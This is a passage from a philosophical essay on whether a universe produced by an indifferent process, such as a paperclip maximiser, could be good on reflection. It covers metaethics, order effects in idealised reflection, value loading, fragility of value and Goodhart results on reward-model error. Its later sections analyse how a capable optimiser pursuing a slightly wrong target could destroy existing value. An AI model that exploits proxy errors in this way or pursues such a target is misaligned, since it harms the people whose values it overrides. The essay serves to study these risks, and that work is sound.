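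In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends realism, describes Street's treatment of the Tuesday case. If the man's preferences changed at midnight, his Monday self and his Tuesday self would be in conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. So Street imagines someone called Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Indy stays as calm as a Buddhist monk who has distanced himself from the pain of hot coals. He arguably doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, and his choice starts to look sane.

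Chappell objects that this is no longer the man Parfit described, because Indy's pain feels different on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it was Tuesday. Chappell therefore proposes a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and a machine that would give Indy the full experience of intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as he first seemed.

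Street's defence makes Indy intelligible by finding a familiar concern in him, the wish not to suffer. We can find no similar concern in someone who endorses a universe of paperclips, unless the paperclips are conscious or serve some purpose, in which case they are no longer useless forms. But a person can be unintelligible to us without being mistaken, and Street could reasonably say that Chappell has shown only that such a person is unintelligible.

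Suppose she is right that a perfectly coherent valuer could rank useless forms above everything else without making any error. In the earlier notation, V(*m*, paperclips) is then favourable for some possible mind *m*. But the four-step argument, read by the initial standard, needs V(*m₀*, paperclips) to be favourable, where *m₀* is an actual human mind, and the possibility of a mind like *m* is no evidence of that.

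The eccentrics do show that consistency alone does not rule out paperclips. If human reflection rejects paperclips, that is because of what people care about when they start reflecting. Chappell makes a similar point in the comments on *Moral lottery* (2011). He says that reflective equilibrium can remove inconsistencies, but that whether it leads to a view that condemns pain or one that favours it depends on the starting point.

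Parfit thought that cases of this kind refute subjectivism. The premises of his Agony Argument are that we have reasons now to avoid future agony and that subjective accounts of reasons cannot explain why. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts the first premise and agrees that the argument is valid, but maintains that subjectivists can explain these reasons. In his favour, agony involves somebody who badly wants it to stop, so a subjectivist can appeal to that desire even when the person's earlier self didn't care. Since a paperclip involves no such person, a subjectivist could hold that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, but that nobody has a reason to make paperclips unless they already want them or something they lead to.

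### The open question

Realists doubt that even human reflection would settle what is good. G. E. Moore's open question argument extends this doubt to any natural property, such as being what humanity would favour after idealisation. Someone can agree that an outcome has that property and still sensibly ask whether the outcome is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concludes that goodness is not the same thing as that property.

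In "Intrinsic Value", a chapter of his *Ethics*, Moore says that we can't show an action is right just by proving that any beings, "human or non-human", have some attitude towards it. He says something similar about what is intrinsically good. If he is correct, step 1 is false as it stands, and only the weaker version open to realists, which adds "probably", could be true.

Yudkowsky answers that the identity between goodness and extrapolated volition was never supposed to be obvious. People start with a feeling that some acts are right, without a theory of what that feeling is about. It takes a lot of thought to see the feeling as the brain's rough attempt to compute a function, so we should expect the question to feel open for a while. Similarly, someone can understand what a prime number is and still have to work out whether 1,009 is prime.

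This is a good answer to the argument as Moore framed it, but realists have a doubt that would remain even if the work were finished. Suppose two people know every fact and reason without error, yet their idealised values still differ. It seems they can disagree about which of them, if either, is right. On Yudkowsky's theory, they are talking about the outputs of two different functions and so have nothing to disagree about. Parfit would say this leaves out the normative part. He holds that normativity is either an illusion or "involves irreducibly normative facts". *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Gibbard's phrase for the extra property realists want, "conclusive to-be-doneness".

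A defender of Yudkowsky can ask what this remaining doubt is about, since no fact or argument is left to resolve it. The realist will answer that there is still a moral fact, which the two people may be unable to reach by reflection. If morality requires such facts and there are none, then nothing is good, including paperclips.

### Would realism make the verdict more credible?

If goodness doesn't depend on human attitudes, it might seem that anything could turn out to be good. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, Carlsmith imagines philosophers proving that there is an overriding duty to maximise the amount of helium. People follow the proof and find no gap in it, but remain completely unmoved. Perhaps some of them make helium out of duty and try to raise their children to like it. Carlsmith distinguishes three views by how they treat such a case and what they imply about a paperclip maximiser.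 The last column below follows from his definitions.

| View | What the maximiser should do | What it would want after ideal reflection | Could a paperclip universe be good for us if our ideal reflection never favoured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism: value is independent of us, and understanding it may leave us cold | Promote whatever is truly good | Maximise paperclips | Yes |
| Internalist realism: value is independent of us, and full understanding would move anyone | Promote whatever is truly good | Promote whatever is truly good | No |
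| Internalist anti-realism: value depends on what the valuer would care about after idealisation | Maximise paperclips | Maximise paperclips | No |

Only externalist realism allows a universe of paperclips to be good even if we would never come to see it as good. Such a universe still wouldn't be vindicated, because our values would never endorse it on reflection.

It is also doubtful that externalist realism makes such a verdict likely. Chappell, who holds the view, argues in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) that the basic truths about value could not have been otherwise, so saying that helium might be what matters can only mean that we don't know it isn't. He thinks we do know. An internalist can rule out helium on the formal ground that it would never appeal to us, but Chappell prefers the substantive ground that people matter and helium does not. This also lets him say that a fool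 who wanted only helium, even after ideal reflection, would be wrong. He expects realism to allow smaller surprises. For example, he is nearly certain that he would reject prioritarianism (the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off) even after ideal reflection, yet he gives it some chance of being true.

Street thinks realists aren't entitled to this confidence. In a passage quoted in *Moral lottery*, she observes that there are countless coherent systems of value and that realists must believe that only one or a few of them are true. She says that insisting ours is among them, without independent evidence, is like insisting that you have won the New York Lottery when all you know is that you entered it. Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works. No draw decided whether pain is bad, so he doesn't have to give "pain is good"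 the same odds as "pain is bad". Parfit makes a related reply that if a despot demanded proof, without any assumptions about the time, that a clock is right, our failure to provide it wouldn't show that the clock was wrong.

Neither side of this dispute gives us reason to think paperclips matter. If Chappell and Parfit are right, we can keep our present confidence that they don't. If Street is right about what realism implies, the true system of value would probably look bizarre to us, because most possible systems do. But a system that values paperclips would be only one of countless possibilities, and our ignorance would give us no reason to pick it.

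### Four outcomes

Some strange futures would be much easier to endorse than others. One way to compare them is to ask how much a person who accepts most of Frankena's list would have to change their mind to endorse each one.

*Paperclips alone* contain nothing on Frankena's list. Beauty, harmony and proportion come closest, since a paperclip has quite a neat shape, but Frankena counts these only in objects that someone contemplates, and nobody is left to contemplate the paperclips. To endorse this universe on reflection, a person would have to find value in something unconnected with anything they care about, and then rank it above everything they do care about. Information might cause such a change, as learning about snails might cause a desire to count grass, but this would replace the person's values rather than correct them. It is hard to describe an argument that would lead someone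 there.

*Unconscious but intricate structures* might be crystals the size of moons, with patterns that never repeat. A person could find some value in them by continuing to value beauty but dropping the condition that somebody contemplates it. Moore once argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either, though he later came to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness. To prefer the crystals to an inhabited world, a person would still have to rank unseen beauty above love, knowledge and everything else that requires a mind. If people already value intricacy for its own sake, the crystals are not useless forms, so endorsing them would do little to support endorsing paperclips.

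A universe filled with copies of one blissful experience contains consciousness and pleasure. A committed hedonist might approve of it without adopting new values, but would still have to decide whether the billionth identical copy adds as much value as the first, or any at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, most philosophers who have written about intrinsic value have not been hedonists. To approve of this universe, they would have to stop counting friendship, understanding, freedom and achievement as intrinsically good, along with "adventure and novelty", which endless repetition excludes almost by definition. That is a large change of mind, but some people have found arguments for it convincing. A person could also think the bliss good but still consider it a terrible waste of a universe.

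Endorsing *an unfamiliar but populated civilisation* might require no change in values. Its inhabitants could have friendships, discoveries and jokes that no human would recognise, and a human observer might only need to learn what was going on. In *Moral lottery*, Chappell suggests judging whether an alien species is on the right track morally by how its members behave. If they are sympathetic and care about the well-being of others, we can be reasonably confident in them, whatever process produced them. If they enjoy gratuitous torture, we will find them abhorrent. A galaxy of coherent Caligulas would have consciousness, activity, pleasure and probably considerable achievement, yet many people would find it harder to endorse than a galaxy of crystals, because the crystal galaxy would contain no torture.

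## Whether reflection gives one answer

Someone torn between the galaxy of crystals and the galaxy of Caligulas might hope to settle the matter by thinking for longer. That hope assumes that reflection would lead to a single answer, and so does the four-step argument. The argument's "may" expresses ignorance about a verdict that already exists, like the trillionth digit of pi. If two people calculate that digit and get different answers, at least one has made a mistake. But if the same person could reflect in two equally careful ways, they might approve of a universe after one and deplore it after the other. Perhaps neither way involves a mistake, in which case there is no single verdict to be ignorant of.

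Vindicating an outcome requires a verdict from reflection. The earlier notation, V(*m₀*, *x*), treats idealisation as a single process. If there are several, V needs a third argument specifying which one. "Good on reflection" is then incomplete until someone names the process, as "to the left" is until someone says of what.

If two courses of reflection lead to different answers, realists can say that at most one answer is true. Idealising subjectivists have no further standard to check the answers against, so the disagreement is a bigger problem for them.

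### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch, a realist, thinks subjectivists have no good reason to idealise. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out his argument from "Why Idealize?" (2005). If you want to know the time, you have good reason to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading on your watch *made* it that time, any reading would be right and a fresh battery would not improve it. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in this second position. If a person's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see why her actual desires should need correcting.

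Subjectivists can answer that actual desires give the wrong results. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be miserable. Enoch grants that idealising gives more plausible results but doesn't think this is enough to justify it. Someone who adjusts a theory until it gives the answers they already believed seems to be treating those answers as independently true. He makes an exception for philosophers who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that Lewis, Railton and Brandt presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

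Sobel himself replies that an uninformed desire is often not really for its object. The woman wants a marriage she has imagined, and the one on offer is different. He compares idealisation to a careful ice cream tasting. The organisers have the taster rinse her mouth between flavours, and they vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They want her to respond to the flavours as they are, and they need no opinion about which she ought to like. Sobel also denies that a good must connect with our present desires to count as ours, since people happily take advice about restaurants from locals with similar tastes.

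Enoch was not persuaded. His rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, begins with the same complaint, that these philosophers usually privilege some of our actual responses instead of counting them all. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both sides have missed that subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

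Sobel's reply works, I think it is fair to say, for idealisation by information.

On this narrow version, there is no reason to make the idealised person calmer, kinder, more consistent or more intelligent, except where this helps her see what an option would be like. There is also less to be ignorant of in the paperclip case, because someone can learn most of what a universe of paperclips would be like from a single paperclip.

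### Lives that no one person can know

Sobel had earlier criticised idealisation. His "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) and Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) both questioned whether one person could hold all the information such theories require. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would have to know what each would be like. But once you have experienced a few, you can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody.

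The difficulty grows when the options are whole lives. Suppose a woman wants to compare life in a silent convent with life as a war reporter. A nun experiences the silence as she does partly because she hasn't spent twenty years under shellfire. If the woman tries the two lives in turn, the first will affect how she experiences the second. If someone wipes her memory in between, she will experience each life accurately, but nobody will remember both. Restoring both sets of memories at the end doesn't help much, because she will then remember the convent as a former war reporter would.

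Instead, a different copy of her could live each life, and the copies could then confer. They would need a rule for combining their opinions, and different rules could favour different lives.

The best reply is that many comparisons don't require complete information. A person can know that a first kiss is better than a broken leg without having sampled every kiss. Sobel himself still thought in 2009 that informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being, though he accepted that they face serious criticisms. The objection is also weakest when applied to a paperclip universe, because nobody lives there and so there is no perspective inside it that an outsider might fail to grasp. To prefer something else, a person only needs to understand one alternative well enough to see that it is better.

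### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith has described idealising subjectivism as something like his best guess about the nature of value, but he doubts that full information, even if someone could have it, would settle what is good for that person. His doubts concern indeterminacy, circularity and what he calls passivity.

Carlsmith illustrates *indeterminacy* by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its ideal world, in which elaborate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something Carlsmith has no concept of. He asks whether it is conscious, and galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is "no". Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

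A being that started out human and then learned everything approves of the mirror world, which is close to a universe of useless forms. If galaxy Joe's idealisation is the right one, step 1 makes the mirror world good for Carlsmith. But perhaps galaxy Joe has gone wrong, and another equally well-informed version of Carlsmith would have chosen the puppies. Carlsmith can't find anything that would make one of them the true authority.

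A more ordinary example is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without any false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that reading it would make her an egoist too, and that she would then be glad of the change. Even if she predicted this effect perfectly, she could still not know whether a proper idealisation would include reading the book.

Carlsmith replies for the subjectivist that different idealisations might converge, or at least agree on enough. He thinks few of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium. "Good on reflection" could be vague in the same harmless way as "bald", which is true of some people even though nobody can say exactly how much hair loss it takes.

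Some people would act as if reflection converges on a single answer, because they think nothing is lost by following reflection even if it doesn't converge. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this is true only of people whose values are still unformed. An altruist with firm convictions would lose a lot if she let an arbitrary procedure turn her into an egoist.

Choosing a procedure for reflection raises a problem of *circularity*. People could use their actual preferences about how to reflect, but those may conflict, and some people would prefer to stop inquiring early and keep their illusions. The alternative is to use the preferences they would have after idealisation, but then they would have to choose an idealisation before they could choose one. A committee would have the same problem if it tried to pick the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

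Requiring a procedure to approve of itself does not remove the circularity. Carlsmith points out that if he could brainwash you into becoming a paperclip maximiser, he could probably also make you look back on the brainwashing as enlightening.

A better reply is to proceed in small steps, with the person choosing each one as they are at that point. You might first get some sleep, then talk to people who disagree with you, then read more history, and only later consider enlarging your brain. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to defer to this process. The commenter who proposed it admitted that even the simple steps involve value judgements, and that the person faces the hard choices again after making the obvious improvements. A long series of small steps can also lead somewhere the person would have hated at the start.

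The third problem, *passivity*, concerns people who always look to some other self for the answer. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and one day you get full information. What you should do now depends on what you would choose, but you are trying to base your choice on what you should do. You will keep reasoning in a circle unless at some point you simply choose.

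Carlsmith notes that a subjectivist can avoid the circle by relying on desires, which may arise without anyone deciding to have them. A fully informed person might just find that she wants the puppies. But if she also finds that she wants the mirror world, she will still have to choose between them.

Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values through their choices, and that subjectivism should therefore look more like existentialism than like an inferior substitute for realism. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self's authority, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to.

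This weakens the argument for a universe of useless forms. If idealised selves are only advisers, even a favourable verdict from one of them would not show that the universe had been good for us all along. Whether to accept the advice would be partly up to us, and until we decided, there would be no complete answer to discover.

### Two arguments in two orders

One person could reach two verdicts without making a mistake either time. Suppose Ana cares about beauty and about people, and she hasn't decided whether a galaxy of crystals that nobody will ever see would be better than an empty one. She is going to hear two arguments.

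Moore compares a beautiful world with an ugly one, both unseen, to suggest that beauty can be good even if no one is there to enjoy it.

Argument B starts from the principle that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. Unseen crystals do nobody any good, so they have no value.

If Ana hears A first, she accepts that unseen beauty is good, and then rejects B's principle because she already knows a counterexample. If she hears B first, she accepts its principle. When she then hears A, she still feels some attraction to Moore's beautiful world, but she puts this down to habit, since every beautiful thing she has known had someone to enjoy it.

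Call her undecided state *s₀*, the state of valuing unseen beauty *a*, and the state of denying it any value *b*. Treat each argument as a function from one state to the next:

A(*s₀*) = *a* and B(*a*) = *a*, so B(A(*s₀*)) = *a*

B(*s₀*) = *b* and A(*b*) = *b*, so A(B(*s₀*)) = *b*

In both cases, Ana has heard the same arguments, only in a different order. She also knows the same facts about the crystals, and her final view is consistent in each case.

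In the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, someone who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule reaches the same result whichever piece of evidence comes first. Ana's case is different because the first argument changes which premises of the second she will accept.

Someone could tell Ana that she would have reached the opposite conclusion if she had heard the arguments in the other order, and full information presumably includes that fact. Learning it might make her undecided again, in which case her reflection gives no verdict. But she might keep her view and find fault with how her other self reasoned. If she values unseen beauty, she can say that her other self accepted a sweeping principle without looking for exceptions, and if she doesn't, she can say that her other self trusted a pretty picture. Ana can't start again, as the ice cream taster can by rinsing her mouth,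 because she has already heard the arguments.

### Some paths, most paths, every path

A *path* is a complete course of idealisation, including the order in which a person learns facts, hears arguments and has experiences. Some paths clearly don't count, such as those that include a murder pill or a blow to the head. The *admissible* paths are those that do count. If V(*m₀*, *x*, *p*) is the verdict that *m₀* reaches on *x* by path *p*, then "*m₀* would endorse *x* on reflection" could mean any of these:

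- *On some path:* V(*m₀*, *x*, *p*) is favourable for at least one admissible *p*.
- *On most paths:* it is favourable for more than half of them.
- *On every path:* it is favourable for all of them.

Adding a third item, C, to Ana's reflection shows how much depends on which paths are admissible. In C, she tries to imagine the crystals and notices that she keeps putting herself in the scene as a viewer. If she does C before hearing A, she no longer trusts Moore's thought experiment, and A does not persuade her. If she has already accepted A, she decides that C reveals a limit of her imagination and is no evidence about value. So she ends up endorsing the crystals only if A comes before both B and C.

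| Rule for admissible paths | Orders allowed | Orders that endorse the crystals |
|---|---|---|
| Any order will do | All six | 2 of 6 |
| Argue first, imagine afterwards | ABC, BAC | 1 of 2 |
| Imagine first, argue afterwards | CAB, CBA | 0 of 2 |
| Begin with the case for the unfamiliar thing | ABC, ACB | 2 of 2 |

Each rule is defensible. Lewis, who made full imagination the ideal condition for valuing, might prefer the third. A person who worries about narrow-mindedness might prefer the fourth, which makes the endorsement unanimous. Choosing between the rules means deciding how much to trust imagination, principle and first impressions, and facts about crystals can't settle that.

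Endorsement on at least one path is too weak a test for vindication. Some sequence of true facts and plausible arguments may well lead a given person to approve of almost anything, including paperclips. The same outcome can also be endorsed on one admissible path and condemned on another, as the crystals are in the first row. The first path is no better a reason to call the outcome vindicated than the second is to call it worthless.

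It may be impossible for any outcome to be endorsed on every path. Even a happy and populated galaxy would fail if, on a single admissible path, someone read a book that convinced them that no amount of happiness can make up for one child's suffering. Requiring endorsement on only most paths is less strict, but we would need a way to count them. Ana's six orders are easy to count because the example treats them as equally important. Real paths differ in countless small ways, and someone has to decide whether reading the same book on a different day makes a second path.

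Even when paths of reflection disagree, some verdicts can be less doubtful than others. An outcome fails the some-path test if no admissible path ends in approval, and paperclips could fail it even if the paths agreed on nothing else. Carlsmith's remark about bricks and helium suggests that the paths may agree much more about what to reject than about what to choose. The four-step argument is therefore easy to support only on the some-path reading, on which endorsement means very little. On the other two readings, its defender needs a reason to think that many of the ways people could properly reflect would lead them to approve of useless forms.

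### Doing without a final answer

People who design AI systems have to make decisions before philosophers settle which paths of reflection are admissible, and some recent proposals try to make the answer matter less. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that certain limits should hold regardless of the result of extrapolation. They want AI systems to aim at competence, meaning success at the user's actual problem, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A system may not violate these constraints to get better results. For example, it may not exaggerate the benefits of a treatment, even if doing so might persuade more patients to take it.

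Kazeev and Phan contrast this with Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity's extrapolated volition. If a machine following that proposal concluded that idealised humanity would endorse some kindly deception, it would deceive people. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the deception even if the conclusion were correct. They reason that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help achieve almost any set of goals, so people can see why these matter without knowing humanity's final values.

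Accuracy and competence would help a paperclip maximiser too. Honesty and lawfulness are what protect people from such a machine, and Kazeev and Phan concede that extrapolation isn't guaranteed to favour them. They also accept that their choice of limits belongs to a particular tradition, but argue that the limits can be tested against something other than popular approval, such as whether a claim is true. Their proposal is best understood as a rule about how machines may act, so it could make an act unjustified without showing that the act's result was bad.

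In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, but they do not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. Their target instead changes as people and communities revise their goals, and users keep the authority to decide what a system should help them become. This avoids having to pick one path in advance, but it leaves no final verdict that could vindicate an outcome, only the verdicts people reach along the way. That brings back the difficulties of a standard that changes with the person.

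Both proposals concern many people, whereas Ana had trouble reaching a single verdict on her own. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that a society has a deep, perhaps hidden, objective that everyone's better self would endorse. On that view, which they associate with Yudkowsky among others, all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They think societies contain serious conflicts of value that nobody can argue away, and that people live together by managing those conflicts, partly through a shared sense of what behaviour is appropriate where. They worry that trying to align everyone would end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

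This view describes how actual societies work, and it doesn't prove that people would still disagree after unlimited reflection. But it removes one reason to expect agreement, since a society can function well without a common will. If people have no common will, the initial standard is billions of standards, and an outcome could be good by some and bad by others. A treaty might get people to accept crystals in one galaxy and people in the next, but those who saw no value in the crystals would be tolerating them without endorsing them on reflection.

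## The chance that an indifferent process reaches an endorsed outcome

Suppose all those people finished reflecting, came to approve of the crystals, and made no mistake that anyone could find. Nothing would follow about how many crystals there are going to be. The four-step argument concludes that an outcome of an indifferent process *may* be good, and much of its interest comes from hearing this as a claim that the outcome has a decent chance of being good. That chance depends on two things we don't know, which outcome the process will reach and what reflection would make of it. Let p(*x*) be the probability that the process ends in outcome *x*, and q(*x*) the probability that reflection would endorse *x*. Then

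P(endorsed) = Σ p(*x*) q(*x*)

summed over all outcomes. This is right for an indifferent process, because the fact that it reached *x* is no evidence that *x* is good. With a good gardener it would be some evidence, and the true figure would be higher.

### Value loading

What people would endorse after reflection is hypothetical. You might love Lisbon if you saw it, but that alone won't make you go there. Likewise, facts about what idealised people would approve of have no effect on the world unless something connects them to what an agent does. *Value loading* is the problem of making that connection in a machine, so that it pursues what is in fact valuable.

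*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) quotes Bostrom's reasons for thinking that the obvious method, writing the values into the program, is "hopelessly out of reach". Programming languages have no basic term for happiness, so someone would have to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Philosophers can't agree on a definition even in ordinary words.

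A less direct method is to give the machine a goal that refers to the values without stating them. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. Because the machine is uncertain what those values are, it assigns probabilities to possible descriptions, which might be 3% for one and 17% for another, and acts on the weighted average. It would have little reason to harm people in the meantime, since the values in the envelope probably forbid that.

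The verdict of ideal reflection could replace the letter in the envelope. But someone would have to build a machine that aims at whatever the envelope contains, and Bostrom calls his version of this scheme "wildly computationally intractable". Petersen adds that a machine which revises its goals in light of the facts may drift towards goals that are easy to satisfy, like a person who can't reach the grapes and decides they never wanted them. If the scheme worked, the machine would be tracking value, so it would not be an indifferent process.

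If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, we can't count on a machine to acquire human values just by becoming more intelligent. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he holds that nearly any level of it could be combined with nearly any final goal. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very dim system that can't hold a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and Bostrom thinks such a goal would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

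The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom thinks we could predict a machine's goals if its designers were competent, or if they had copied its mind from a human brain. To show that a machine with the wrong goals will probably produce something worthless, we also need a claim about how much value remains when the goals are slightly wrong.

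### Twenty features

*Fragility of value* is the claim that a future optimised for slightly wrong values loses nearly all its worth. In *An even deeper atheism*, an essay on trust and control in the age of advanced AI, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's view that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one thing. Without boredom, people might replay a single perfect experience for ever. Without any concern for contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, the future might appear to flourish with nobody there to enjoy it. Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that these are rather particular ways for values to be slightly wrong.

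The claim depends on how the features of a future combine to make it good, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose 20 features matter, such as consciousness, variety and friendship, and an indifferent process has an even chance of getting each one acceptably right, independently of the others. If a good future needs all 20, the chance of a good one is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If each acceptable feature instead adds a twentieth of the maximum value, the same process produces half the maximum on average.

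There are also rules between these two:

| How the features combine | Expected value, as a share of the maximum | Chance of at least half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A good future needs all 20 | about 0.0001% | about 1 in a million |
| Each missing feature halves the value | 0.3% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| Three are essential, and otherwise all 20 add up | 7% | about 10% |
| All 20 add up | 50% | 59% |

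Yudkowsky's stated view is closest to the third row. He says that losing some single features would destroy all value and that losing others wouldn't. With three essential features, failure is already much more likely than success, but a 10% chance of success is still far higher than one in a million.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Nobody knows how many features matter, and a 50% chance for each is generous, since there is no reason to think a process with no regard for friendship would produce it half the time. If the chance for each feature were 1%, the expected value would be 1% of the maximum even if the features' values simply add up.

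It is also doubtful that the features are independent. Most of what people value requires minds, so a process that leaves no minds fails on nearly every feature. If the 20 features were either all present or all absent, with an even chance of each, the strictest rule would give a 50% chance of a perfect future. The expected value in the last row would still be half the maximum, but the only possible outcomes would be the maximum and zero.

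### Selecting hard for nearly the right thing

Unlike the toy process, a maximiser aims at something, and the best argument for fragility concerns what happens when an agent aims very hard at a target that is nearly right. In Carlsmith's informal version, two standards of value can agree well enough over the cases people usually meet, but an extreme optimiser searches a vastly larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the fact that an outcome is the best possible by the wrong standard is no evidence of its worth by the right one. Its expected worth is then about the same as that of a random arrangement of matter, which is mostly dust and gas.

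Part of this has a mathematical treatment. Let V be the true value of an outcome (a number here, and no longer a mind's verdict), let X be an error, and let the agent's target be

U = V + X

Suppose the agent searches a large pool of possible outcomes and accepts only those where U is at least a threshold *t*. Raising *t* means optimising harder. How much V does the agent get?

Suppose the target score U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. If V and X are independent and both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and the same spread, the expected V is exactly half of U, so an outcome that scores 10 on the target has an expected true value of 5. A wider spread of errors makes the fraction smaller, but selecting for a higher U still raises the expected V.

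The result changes if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Fewer than 1% of normally distributed values above four standard deviations are also above five. If an error's chance of exceeding *x* is instead 1/*x*³, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5, and 97% of those above 100 are also above 101. Once an error is large, a slightly larger one is almost as likely. A score of 100 on the target then most likely comes from one enormous error and an ordinary V.

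Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, set this out in a blog post named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formal theorem is in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. It requires that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. Roughly, when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them is almost certainly huge by itself. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > *x*) / P(X > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows.
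- The tail of V is thinner than that of X by more than a linear factor. That is, *t*ᵖ P(V > *t*) / P(X > *t*) approaches 0 for some *p* greater than 1.

Under these conditions, the expected V of the accepted outcomes approaches the average V of the whole pool as *t* increases. Mild selection may raise expected V, but extreme selection removes the gain. A companion theorem shows that for light tails, where P(X > *t* + 1) / P(X > *t*) approaches 0, expected V grows without limit if V is independent of X and has no upper limit.

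El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of further optimisation depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If the errors follow a power law with a thick enough tail, it may be unwise to select more narrowly than about the top half of the candidates, even when the target's overall correlation with the goal is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%.

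How bad it is to get the average of the pool depends on what the pool contains. An average plan among those people have written is mediocre but not deadly, while the average over every arrangement of matter the agent could bring about is close to worthless. So the theorem can't establish that a nearly right target leads to a dead universe without the added premise that most of what the agent could do is worthless.

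Independence is a strong assumption as well. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to the blog post, proves that selection never does worse than choosing at random when errors are independent, but can do worse when they are dependent. Light tails don't guarantee success either. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal, and the target equals V except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it includes a normal error with twice the spread of V. Under extreme selection, expected V falls to zero, because the highest scores all come from mediocre outcomes with large positive errors.

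A commenter on the blog post thought that dependence is the usual case. For example, smiles stop indicating happiness once imitation faces far outnumber people, and random noise is a poor model of that change. Kwa and Thomas had already said that independence fails in practice. They replied under the post that earlier work had formalised the worry that an agent will use your atoms for something else, and that they wanted to show that things can go wrong even without it. Their theorem is therefore about noisy measurement, while Carlsmith's informal argument is about a standard that stops working in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith's argument is closer to the paperclip case, but there is no comparably clean theorem for how different two standards must be before it applies.

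Evidence about real errors is limited. Kwa and colleagues used one small and one medium-sized reward model (a program trained to score text by how much people would like it) to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 chatbot-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but earlier experiments had found that pushing such scores too high makes the text worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, as in their counterexample.

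### Weak processes and strong ones

Erosion and a paperclip maximiser are both indifferent to value, but the maximiser would do far more damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this contrast in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare two machines that have no information about what their designer wants. One acts at random. If it is a robot, it falls over and lies there, and the world stays about as good as it was. The other is superintelligent and does everything in its power to reach states of the world that rate highly on a randomly chosen score. Those states may look nothing like the world we know.

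Both machines are uninformed about value, yet their expected results differ greatly, and in this model the danger comes from competence. Marklund and colleagues measure how many bits of information about the true score the designer would have to build into the second machine's score to make it safe. Under their conditions, that number is impractically large. They also prove that limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and yields something valuable.

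The model matches step 2 of the four-step argument, because the true score depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. But it assumes that nearly all outcomes are worth close to nothing and that the current world is worth much more. Someone who thinks that reflection might endorse a wide range of strange universes will reject that assumption. For everyone else, the model is a reason to ask how powerful an indifferent process is before asking how likely it is to end well, since a weak process mostly leaves existing value in place, while a strong one replaces it and can then end well only by luck.

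### Paperclippers to one another

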